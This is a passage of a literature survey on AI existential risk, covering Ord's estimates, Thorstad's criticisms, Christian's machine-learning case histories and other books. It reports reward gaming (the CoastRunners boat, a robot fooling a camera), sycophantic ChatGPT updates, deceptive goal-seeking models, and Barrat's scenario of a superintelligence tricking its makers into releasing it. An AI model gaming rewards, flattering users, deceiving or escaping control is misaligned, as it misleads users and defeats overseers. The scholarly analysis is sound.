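### What other forecasters said

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and experts on various dangers. They exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed. In 2022 and again in 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The questions differed in ways that affect the comparison with Ord's estimate.

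| Who answered | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI destroys humanity's potential, with or without extinction | Next 100 years | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 5% |
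| AI researchers, 2022 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | None given | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% |

The tournament question excludes the case Ord has in mind, where people survive but lose control, so part of the gap between 10 and 3 per cent comes from different definitions. Definitions don't explain the gap between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters, who answered the same question. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but on much shorter horizons, and they went on to underestimate AI progress. The experts knew more about AI, but many had probably chosen the subject because it worried them.

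Researchers' answers to these surveys also depend heavily on wording. In 2022 the median estimate was 5 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI advances and 10 per cent for one caused by a failure to control AI. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the second catastrophe is a special case of the first and so can't be more probable. The surveys are good evidence that Ord's concern was not unusual among AI researchers, but we can't use them to determine whether the true figure is nearer 10 per cent or 1.

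### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's estimates are too high. He also thinks that if they were right, they would weaken the case for making existential risk an overriding priority.

Thorstad began his criticism of the numbers with climate change, where a much longer study by the researcher John Halstead found the existential risk to be negligible. One reply is that Ord was only adjusting a rough starting estimate, not attempting a detailed climate forecast. In any case, removing climate change altogether would lower Ord's total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Thorstad's more general complaint, that surprising claims need extensive argument before anyone gives them a substantial probability, matters more because it applies to AI. His critics answer that the dispute is partly about which claims are surprising. Ord would find it surprising if people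 could be confident of controlling something more intelligent than themselves.

The moral arithmetic is in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, which starts from a simple model that Ord himself had used. Let each century of human life have value *v* and carry the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

V = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999. Suppose that someone halves the risk in the present century only. If the risk was 20 per cent, the chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, counting the present one, so the gain is half a century. If the risk was 2 per cent, the chance rises by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even eliminating the risk for a hundred years can't be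 worth more than one century of human life. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical values that some advocates claim.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to an estimate that spending $250 billion on biosecurity could save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. That estimate ignores other dangers, which might end humanity even if biosecurity worked. If the background risk is 20 per cent per century and the programme lowers risk only this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life. Thorstad's benchmark for the best work on global health is about $100. Ord's figures of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 overall give about $125 in the same model, which would make biosecurity nearly as cost-effective as the best global health work.

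Ord can escape this conclusion if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, an idea known as the time of perils. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent during the dangerous period and lower afterwards.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
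| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The values become very large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Ord expects humanity to grow in civilisational virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that Ord gives few details of how this would happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. For example, some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's population, so a government of a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as their governments do now. Thorstad thinks this would reduce the risk by far less than is required.

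Ord had anticipated much of this. In March 2020 he said that economists would start with the constant-risk model, and agreed that under it reducing risk is important but not overwhelmingly so. He said it becomes overwhelmingly important only if there is a realistic chance that the risk will fall. The two philosophers therefore accept the same arithmetic but disagree about how likely the risk is to fall.

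AI is central to that disagreement, but *High risk, low reward* deals with it only in a footnote, where Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might itself end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that superintelligence is created at most once, so people who survive its creation need not survive it again. If the AI risk disappeared after this century and Ord's other estimates stayed the same, later centuries would still carry a risk of 8.7 per cent, and survival would be worth about 11 centuries instead of 6. A larger gain depends on the reply's further claim that a benign superintelligence might permanently suppress the other dangers too.

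*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make reducing risk very valuable. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to one in a million. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries, even after multiplying by that 1 per cent. The calculation is correct, but nearly all the value comes from an unlikely future that nobody knows how to forecast. People who distrust decisions based on small chances of enormous gains will not be persuaded. The case for working on AI risk does not depend on this argument if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate, because a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century threatens many people who are already alive.

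### How Ord's view has changed

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst path for emissions now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much warming carbon dioxide causes. He judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. He found that some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI, while others had lowered them. He declined to give new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

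Ord had written the book when the leading AI systems were game-playing agents trained to win. Language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had taken from Bostrom and Yudkowsky no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on an enormous amount of text about human values, and the problem had shifted from teaching machines those values to making the values guide what machines do. But the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, which he counted as good news.

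Some of the reassurance did not last. Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Ord was describing how reinforcement learning had made language models goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive.

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said he thought there was an even chance of transformative AI by 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. He thought AI improving itself would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible.

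If there is an even chance of such systems by 2038, the chance of them arriving within the hundred years that *The Precipice* covers must be well above the 50 per cent Ord used in 2020. If that chance were 90 per cent and the chance of losing control were still one in five, the risk would be 18 per cent. To keep the risk at 10 per cent, he would have to think that the chance of losing control had fallen to about one in nine. He now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, to be lifted only if society finds a compelling case for building it.

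## The Alignment Problem and its case histories from machine learning

Brian Christian makes his case in *The Alignment Problem* (2020) through the failures of real systems, whereas Ord argues from probabilities. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021, *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem*), Christian said he tried to sidestep the debate over whether advanced AI is dangerous. He instead told "a bunch of stories" and expected readers to reach the conclusion themselves.

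When Christian began full-time work on the book in 2016, he thought that Bostrom had already warned about the long-term risks, and that Cathy O'Neil, in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, had warned about the algorithms that companies and public bodies were using. He wanted to report what researchers were doing in response. The first part of his book, "Prophecy", covers systems that classify and predict. "Agency" covers reinforcement learning and its roots in psychology, including B. F. Skinner's discovery that he could teach a pigeon to bowl if he first rewarded it just for looking at the ball. "Normativity" covers ways of teaching machines what people want, such as imitation and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning.

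Christian argues that making today's software fair and keeping future AI under control are one project, because both require that a system trained on data do what people want. About half the people he interviewed disagreed.

Reviewers liked the book, and in 2022 it won a science communication award from the US National Academies. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest for AI safety researchers, compared the book to a well-organised literature survey, but noted that readers sometimes have to work out for themselves how the history bears on safety. One reader, who doubted that a superintelligence would try to remake the world, described in *Book Review* how they combed the book for errors, expecting vague abstractions, and instead found ideas that had passed practical tests. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* applies the book's three parts to autonomous weapons.

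When a book argues through stories, a reader can enjoy all of them without noticing which premises the conclusion needs, so four of the cases are worth following in detail.

### Two measures of fairness

COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and compared scores given before trial with arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts anyone who scored above "low" as flagged.

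| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those flagged, share arrested again (precision) | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not arrested again, share flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low-risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both races, which the second row supports. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

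Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two measures of fairness must conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other and the predictions are imperfect. Suppose that each of two groups has 1,000 people, that 60 per cent of those flagged reoffend (precision), and that the program flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend (recall).

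- In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 300 of them. For precision to be 60 per cent, it must flag 500 people altogether, so 200 of the flags are mistakes. There are 500 people who don't reoffend, and the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40 per cent.
- In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the program flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people altogether, and 120 of the flags are mistakes. There are 700 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17 per cent.

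If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, the general formula is

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates have to differ too.

Chouldechova calculates that if Northpointe lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate, with precision equal for both groups, it would miss about 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffend. Using a different cut-off for each race would avoid this, but then two defendants with the same score could receive different treatment. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt the measure is that it depends on who else is in the group. If police arrested many more black people who posed almost no risk, the black false positive rate would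 fall, though no one already in the group would be treated any better.

The records are also doubtful. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, though it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. More seriously, the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders of one race more often, even the first row of the table is misleading.

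Better predictions would shrink the conflict, but as long as they are imperfect, someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that on one dataset a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

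The team still refused to use the network on patients. A less accurate program, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors considered asthmatics so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this treatment brought their death rate below average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

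Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home but only 5 per cent die in intensive care, while 10 per cent of other pneumonia patients die. The records contain only the 5 and 10 per cent death rates, so a model trained on them would recommend sending asthmatics home, where 20 per cent would die. Testing the model on more records would not expose the mistake, because doctors had treated those asthmatics in intensive care too.

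The researchers knew several ways to correct how the network handled asthma. They still rejected the network because they couldn't interpret it, and so couldn't find out what else it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason as asthma patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate score for each feature, such as age or heart rate, and for a few pairs of features. Doctors can view each score as a graph and redraw any that are wrong. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and the other methods they compared it with. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it also rated patients with chest pain or chronic lung disease as being at lower risk. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*,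 the researchers believe the old network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based program had not.

So their caution was justified, and in this case they lost little or no accuracy by using a readable model. But a doctor will correct only the graphs that look wrong, and so could miss a harmful pattern that seems medically plausible.

### The boat race

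OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

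DeepMind (2020) classifies this as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to its goal. Shaping is often necessary because an agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance. Christian's favourite example comes from Danish researchers in the 1990s, who wanted a simulated cyclist to ride to a destination and rewarded it for getting closer. It rode in circles, because it earned points while approaching the destination and lost none while moving away. At one point per metre, a lap that took it ten metres closer and then ten metres away would earn ten points. Subtracting a point for each metre it moved away would have reduced the reward for a lap to zero.

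This repair works whenever the extra points depend only on how much closer the agent has come to its goal, since any loop then adds up to zero. But the programmers must already have a correct measure of the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that they can't rely on a rough substitute. It calls a pair of rewards unhackable if raising one never lowers the other. If an agent can choose any policy, including ones that involve chance, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the agent's set of policies is limited.

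The boat is a real example of what Bostrom called perverse instantiation, in a system without general intelligence. Its behavior was also harmless, and anyone who watched for a minute could see the problem.

### Nine hundred comparisons

OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to write a reward for a backflip, and few people could demonstrate one or describe it in terms of forces on joints, but almost anyone can recognise one.

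The robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the robot's movements so that the preferred clips get higher totals. Reinforcement learning then changes the robot's behaviour to raise its predicted score, and the person compares new clips. If clips A and B have total scores *a* and *b*, the reward model estimates the chance that a person will prefer A as

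P(A preferred to B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

A one-point lead in predicted reward gives a clip a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead gives it a 95 per cent chance. The team also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, and asked them to compare pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but contractors who knew nothing about the method gave most of the human feedback on the standard tasks. Christiano and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* as one source of the concern behind their work and describe the method as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

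They also reported failures. When they collected all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. An agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The original reward model scored each moment separately, so it could not count rotations. *Preference Transformer* (2023) removed this limitation and taught the same robot a double backflip from 300 comparisons.

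### From backflips to chatbots

To train a chatbot this way, developers have a language model write two or more answers to the same request. People choose the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the adjusted model would otherwise learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI used this method to make GPT-3 follow instructions in early 2022 and to train ChatGPT later that year.

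When Christian finished his book, researchers were still experimenting with training models on people's choices, in tasks such as summarising text, and he could not know how the method would fail with millions of users. People can judge a backflip by watching it, but an answer that looks right to them may be false. Training on their choices therefore also rewards confidence, flattery and agreement with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that praised users' bad ideas, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

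Christian came close to predicting this in 2021. He told Wiblin and Harris that, for the time being, he worried less about deliberate deception than about "bullshit", by which he meant saying whatever works. His example was a robot that was supposed to move an object to a certain place but put it where it only looked right from the camera's angle. He also doubted that the backflip method would extend easily to large questions, such as which of two imaginary front pages from 2030 describes a happier world.

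### One problem or two?

In each of these cases, people trained a system on something they could measure instead of what they cared about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record who was arrested. Doctors wanted to know who could safely stay at home, but their data recorded who died after treatment. OpenAI wanted its system to finish a race but rewarded it for scoring points. Chatbot developers want true and useful answers but reward answers that people approve of. Bostrom's machine that paralyses faces into smiles has the same flaw.

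Christian also describes a case in which greater skill made the flaw worse. In a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, creatures inherited their rewards through evolution and learned during their lives how to get them. Many inherited a liking for trees, which hid them from predators. This helped them only until they became so good at staying near trees that they stopped leaving at all, ran out of food and starved. Although it comes from a toy world, this case supports a link between present and future failures better than the boat does. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's account of the boat, agreed with Christian that the two fields' problems are closely related even at a technical level.

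COMPAS fits the pattern least well. Replacing arrests with a perfect record of crimes would not remove the conflict Chouldechova found between people who want different things. Wiblin raised a similar objection when Christian described the world's biggest problems as alignment problems. Wiblin said people have long known that the pursuit of profit damages the climate, and the damage continues because some groups benefit from it. Christian called this "totally fair". He had wanted to write a tenth chapter on machines that serve people with conflicting preferences, but the book was already about 18 months late.

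A catastrophe also requires more than a bad measure. In Bostrom's argument, the machine hides its aims, resists correction and becomes too powerful to stop. None of the four systems did any of this. OpenAI could switch the boat off, and the hospital researchers declined to use their network. The case histories are good evidence that training often produces something other than what people intended, but they provide little evidence about whether people would lose the ability to fix it. Even if present and future harms had a common cause, that would not settle how to divide money and attention between them.

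Christian's forecast was milder than Bostrom's. He expected a slow takeoff, through systems much like those of 2021, and thought researchers could align the systems they had. He still wanted more people to prepare for the possibility that he was wrong. MIRI, which was more pessimistic, had 20 or 30 staff, and he said he would feel better if several hundred people were working on that possibility.

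## Lesser-known books, 2013–2020

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (October 2013) made much of the long-term case for worrying about AI nine months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, although AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to the subject, credits Bostrom's book with first making that case to the public. Over the next few years, other authors described quite different ways machines might overtake people. In one, copies of human minds take over the economy, and in another, people gradually hand their decisions to software that feels nothing.

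### Barrat's early warning

Barrat opens with a story about an AI whose makers call it the Busy Child. Every few minutes it rewrites its own program and becomes 3 per cent more intelligent, and after two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic is sound, since 234 compounded gains of 3 per cent multiply intelligence by a thousand and take about two days at one rewrite every twelve minutes. But the story assumes that each 3 per cent gain is no harder to find than the last, or in Bostrom's terms, that recalcitrance stays constant. If each rewrite added only 3 per cent of the starting level, 234 of them would make the machine just eight times as intelligent as it was at the start.

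Barrat bases most of the rest of his argument on Omohundro's reasons why a machine would protect itself and acquire resources. He adds that such a machine would probably persuade or trick its makers into releasing it, and that the first AI able to improve itself would already have won any race. He concludes that human extinction is likely unless people start preparing very carefully.

By late 2013 a popular book, *Our Final Invention*, had already covered the intelligence explosion, instrumental convergence, the advantage of moving first and the difficulty of confining a superintelligence. Chapter titles in its 2015 paperback include "Four basic drives" and "A hard takeoff". Bostrom argued for these ideas more carefully and went through the possible remedies one by one. Allison Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, compares both books with one by Ray Kurzweil and credits Bostrom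 with a vocabulary that lets both sides discuss the same questions. She faults all three authors for neglecting earlier technologies whose predicted disasters never came. Her main example is nuclear weapons, where she thinks deliberate cooperation and safeguards helped avert the worst.

Barrat also discovered a change in I. J. Good's views. Good began his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award ceremony in 1998 but did not read aloud. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. The note gives his opinion without a new argument, but it corrects the common picture of Good as an optimist.

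The psychologist Gary Marcus raised the most important objection in a New Yorker piece. He thought Barrat assumed too readily that any sufficiently intelligent system with a goal would try to survive and gather resources. Deep Blue, for example, played superb chess but never tried to acquire anything. This is evidence against the idea that having a goal is enough to produce such drives. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro's version, because Deep Blue could consider only chess moves and had no way to acquire resources. Marcus conceded that the risk would be harder to dismiss once machines could reprogram themselves, and he concluded that Barrat was right to raise the question.

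Other reviewers were mostly favourable. In the Washington Post column *Artificial intelligence*, Miller (2013) urged President Obama to set up a commission on the technology. Seth Baum, in Scientific American (2013), welcomed the book as a counterpoint to Kurzweil's optimism but said only about half a chapter covered what anyone could do. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. Much of the praise on Macmillan's page for *Our Final Invention* also comes from people who were already worried about AI, including MIRI's director at the time and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

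Peter (2014), reviewing Barrat's *Our Final Invention* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found the book better organised than Yudkowsky's writing but less rigorous. He predicted that it would change few settled minds, because Barrat showed little curiosity about why so many AI experts disagreed. The opening chapter contains at least one careless calculation. Barrat writes that tiny machines that copy themselves every minute and a half would number more than 68 billion after ten hours, but they would pass that number in under an hour.

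The Bookseller (2023) reports that Barrat's book first came out in Britain in July 2023, and that its new preface opens with Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google. Barrat has since become gloomier. Publishers Weekly complained that his 2025 sequel, *The Intelligence Explosion*, included few alternative perspectives and "frightens more than it convinces".

*Smarter Than Us*, by Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, also came out before *Superintelligence*. MIRI published it in early 2014. The book is very short and focuses on the difficulty of stating precisely what people value, including everything they would normally leave unsaid.

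### Copied minds and other futures

Barrat and Armstrong, like Bostrom, worry about a machine whose goals are alien to people, while Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, imagines machines with thoroughly human goals. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he supposes that ordinary AI proves too hard to build in time. Instead, "within perhaps a century", as he writes on the book's website, people learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer as an emulation, or "em". This would take fast, cheap computers, very detailed scans, and good models of how brain cells process signals, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

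An em has the skills and memories of the person whose brain it came from, but its owner can copy it or change its speed. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the economics in his *Book Review*. A company that needs a thousand programmers can find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. This makes the supply of workers almost unlimited, so competition pushes wages down to the cost of the computers that ems run on. Even poor ems could retire by slowing down. Suppose an em has saved $10, and running at normal speed costs $100 a year. At a thousandth of that speed, it would experience about a week every twenty years and need only ten cents a year, which is the interest on its savings at 1 per cent.

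Hanson gets this level of detail by applying existing social science to his one strange premise. For example, he cites research suggesting that people lose about 0.1 per cent of their mental performance with each minute of work and regain 1 per cent with each minute of rest, so he gives ems breaks for about a tenth of the working day. His forecast that the economy would double every month has a much weaker basis. It relies partly on the example of a 3D printer that can make half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), replies that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce natural resources, and that all of them would still apply to a printer.

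Caplan's strongest objection is to Hanson's claim that humans would live comfortably on their investments. Hanson argues that ems would depend on the same laws and financial system as humans and would not want to wreck it. But ems think so fast that they would live through many generations in a single human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40 per cent, which requires about a hundred generations a year. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person, so with 25 years to a generation there would be forty. The chance would then be 18 per cent in the first year and 33 per cent by the end of the second, when Hanson thinks the em era might be over. The calculation treats each generation's chance as independent, but institutions that have lasted for thirty generations may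 be unusually stable. Even so, a risk that seems negligible to ems could be serious for the humans living alongside them.

Caplan did not think this would happen, because he expected employers to copy only the most docile workers. Hanson rejected that criticism and the one about growth. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, shared the worry about property and thought ems would trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. He also noted that Hanson considers humans who own no part of the em economy "likely to starve", yet proposes subsidies to bring the em era sooner. Baum found the case for doing so unpersuasive and possibly dangerous, but he praised Hanson for bringing social science to a subject that physicists, programmers and philosophers had dominated.

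Other reviewers admired the book without believing it. Steven Poole, in the Guardian, called the em world a "hellish cyberworld" but enjoyed the extrapolations. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* predicted it would become a classic partly because it contained so much to disagree with. Hanson made modest claims for the book, expecting his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10 per cent overall. Bayesian Investor Blog's *The Age of Em* (2016) is most doubtful about the assumption that human-level intelligence is too complicated to understand soon. Large language models give another reason for doubt, since their developers trained them on text without first having to understand how intelligence works.

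If Hanson were right about emulation, the orthogonality thesis would matter much less, because emulated people ("ems") would start with human values. The danger would come from competition between billions of ems, and economics and law would be the best tools for studying it. Bostrom had also considered emulation and competition among digital workers, but Hanson described a whole society of ems in a full book rather than a chapter.

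Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and robotics at Imperial College London, also starts from the brain in *The Technological Singularity* (2015), but he treats it as a step towards AI. As *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (Perkowitz, 2016) explains, engineers would first copy a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons to a human's 80 billion, then enlarge it and add abilities such as language. Shanahan admits that this relies on breakthroughs nobody can yet specify. Once a machine reached human level, he thinks superintelligence would follow "almost inevitably", partly because of the speed advantage Bostrom had described. Its behaviour would depend on how people built it and what reward they gave it. He thinks a monstrous outcome is unlikely but that the stakes justify attention. Perkowitz found little in the book to suggest that any of this would happen within a lifetime.

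Perkowitz reviewed it together with *Machines of Loving Grace* by John Markoff, a New York Times journalist. Markoff is more interested in the choice engineers already face between building machines to replace people and building them to extend what people can do. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, wanted the latter. Markoff admits that the same technology often does both.

Yuval Noah Harari had many more readers than any of these authors, but superintelligence takes up little of *Homo Deus* (2016). He mentions Bostrom's fear that a superintelligence might exterminate humanity, but gives more space to the possibility that most people will lose their economic and political importance. He argues that intelligence is separating from consciousness. Software that feels nothing can diagnose illnesses and choose investments, and people may come to trust it over their own judgement.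 Most people could lose their importance this way without any conflict with machines, so solving Bostrom's control problem would not prevent it.

In *On the Future* (2018), the astronomer Martin Rees treats AI as one danger alongside nuclear war, climate change and engineered diseases. He finds it plausible that electronic minds will eventually surpass human ones and spread through space, where they would need neither air nor gravity. On that timescale, the replacement of humans could as easily be a stage of evolution as a catastrophe, much like in Tegmark's descendants scenario.

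### Surveys, reportage and essays

Two academics placed superintelligence within existing fields of study. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, discusses it in *Here Be Dragons* (2016) alongside nanotechnology, climate engineering and human enhancement. He mainly argues against the belief that more science is always better, and wants societies to consider the dangers of a line of research before funding it. Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) is narrower and more technical. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats confinement as a problem in computer security, where engineers had long studied how to keep a program from leaking information. Their research could inform Bostrom's boxing method, though it deals with programs that do not try to outwit people.

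In *To Be a Machine* (2017), the journalist Mark O'Connell writes mostly about transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body with technology. He also interviewed Russell and covers the fear of superintelligence. O'Connell rejects the transhumanists' view of people as information that a computer could store, but declines to predict whether their hopes or fears will come true. His objection to their view of human life has little bearing on Bostrom's argument, since a machine does not have to be like a person to be dangerous.

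Tom Chivers, a British science writer, is much more sympathetic in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), also published as *The Rationalists*. The book is about the rationalist community, a loose group that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong and tries to reason more accurately. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but could use your atoms for something else. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2019), Chivers argues that AI is not certain to destroy humanity but that the chance is too large to ignore. He credits the rationalists with making the idea respectable, and sees a "small but non-negligible" probability that people will one day look back on Yudkowsky and Bostrom as having saved the world. According to Hachette's page for the book, it gives reasons why the worriers might be right and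 why they might be wrong.

An obvious weakness of the book is that getting to know a community is a poor way to test its beliefs. Chivers can show that the rationalists are sincere and clever, but sincere, clever people can still share a mistake, especially if they learned the argument from each other. The online reviewer topperfalkon observed that only half of the book concerns AI safety and that its portrait of the community is largely sympathetic. Other reviewers liked it, and dw2blog called it friendly, fair-minded and occasionally critical. Several reviewers were close to the subject. One *Book Review* praises the book's simple explanation of the risks but comes from someone who had been mostly an insider since 2012. Another *Book Review*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has his own long relationship with the community, calls the book a triumph. By his own account, though,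 progress in deep learning had made him take seriously the idea of human-level AI within his lifetime.

John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) contains much more disagreement. He asked twenty-five writers to respond to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1950 that a machine able to learn might make decisions its makers would never accept. Several contributors expected AGI in two to four decades. W. Daniel Hillis, a computer designer, thought advanced machines might regard people as minor annoyances, like ants at a picnic. The geneticist George Church noted that Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used 85,000 watts, whereas a brain needs 20. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted engineers to build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues, though Bostrom had thought this option might disappear as software became more powerful. Steven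 Pinker dismissed the fear of a takeover, arguing that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. However, Omohundro's chess robot would take other people's computers even without that desire.

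## Sceptical books, 2018–2019

Pinker's essay in *Possible Minds* condensed an argument from his *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a defence of science and progress with a chapter on existential threats. Three more sceptical books followed in the autumn of 2019, within weeks of Russell's *Human Compatible*. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had reviewed Barrat, wrote *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Melanie Mitchell, who has studied AI for four decades, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, published *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, whose title is a chat-up line that a neural network wrote.

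These authors make claims about what machines can do and how soon they might do more. Most also make claims about the harm a far more capable machine would be likely to do. These two kinds of claim need separate tests, because such a machine could arrive much sooner than a sceptic expected and still be harmless.

### What machines could not do

Mitchell's main theme is that a network often learns something other than what people intended. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells her example of a graduate student's network that seemed to pick out photographs of animals but was detecting the blurry backgrounds typical of the nature photographs in its training data. Mitchell thought a superintelligence would need common sense, and she saw no sign that machines would soon have it.

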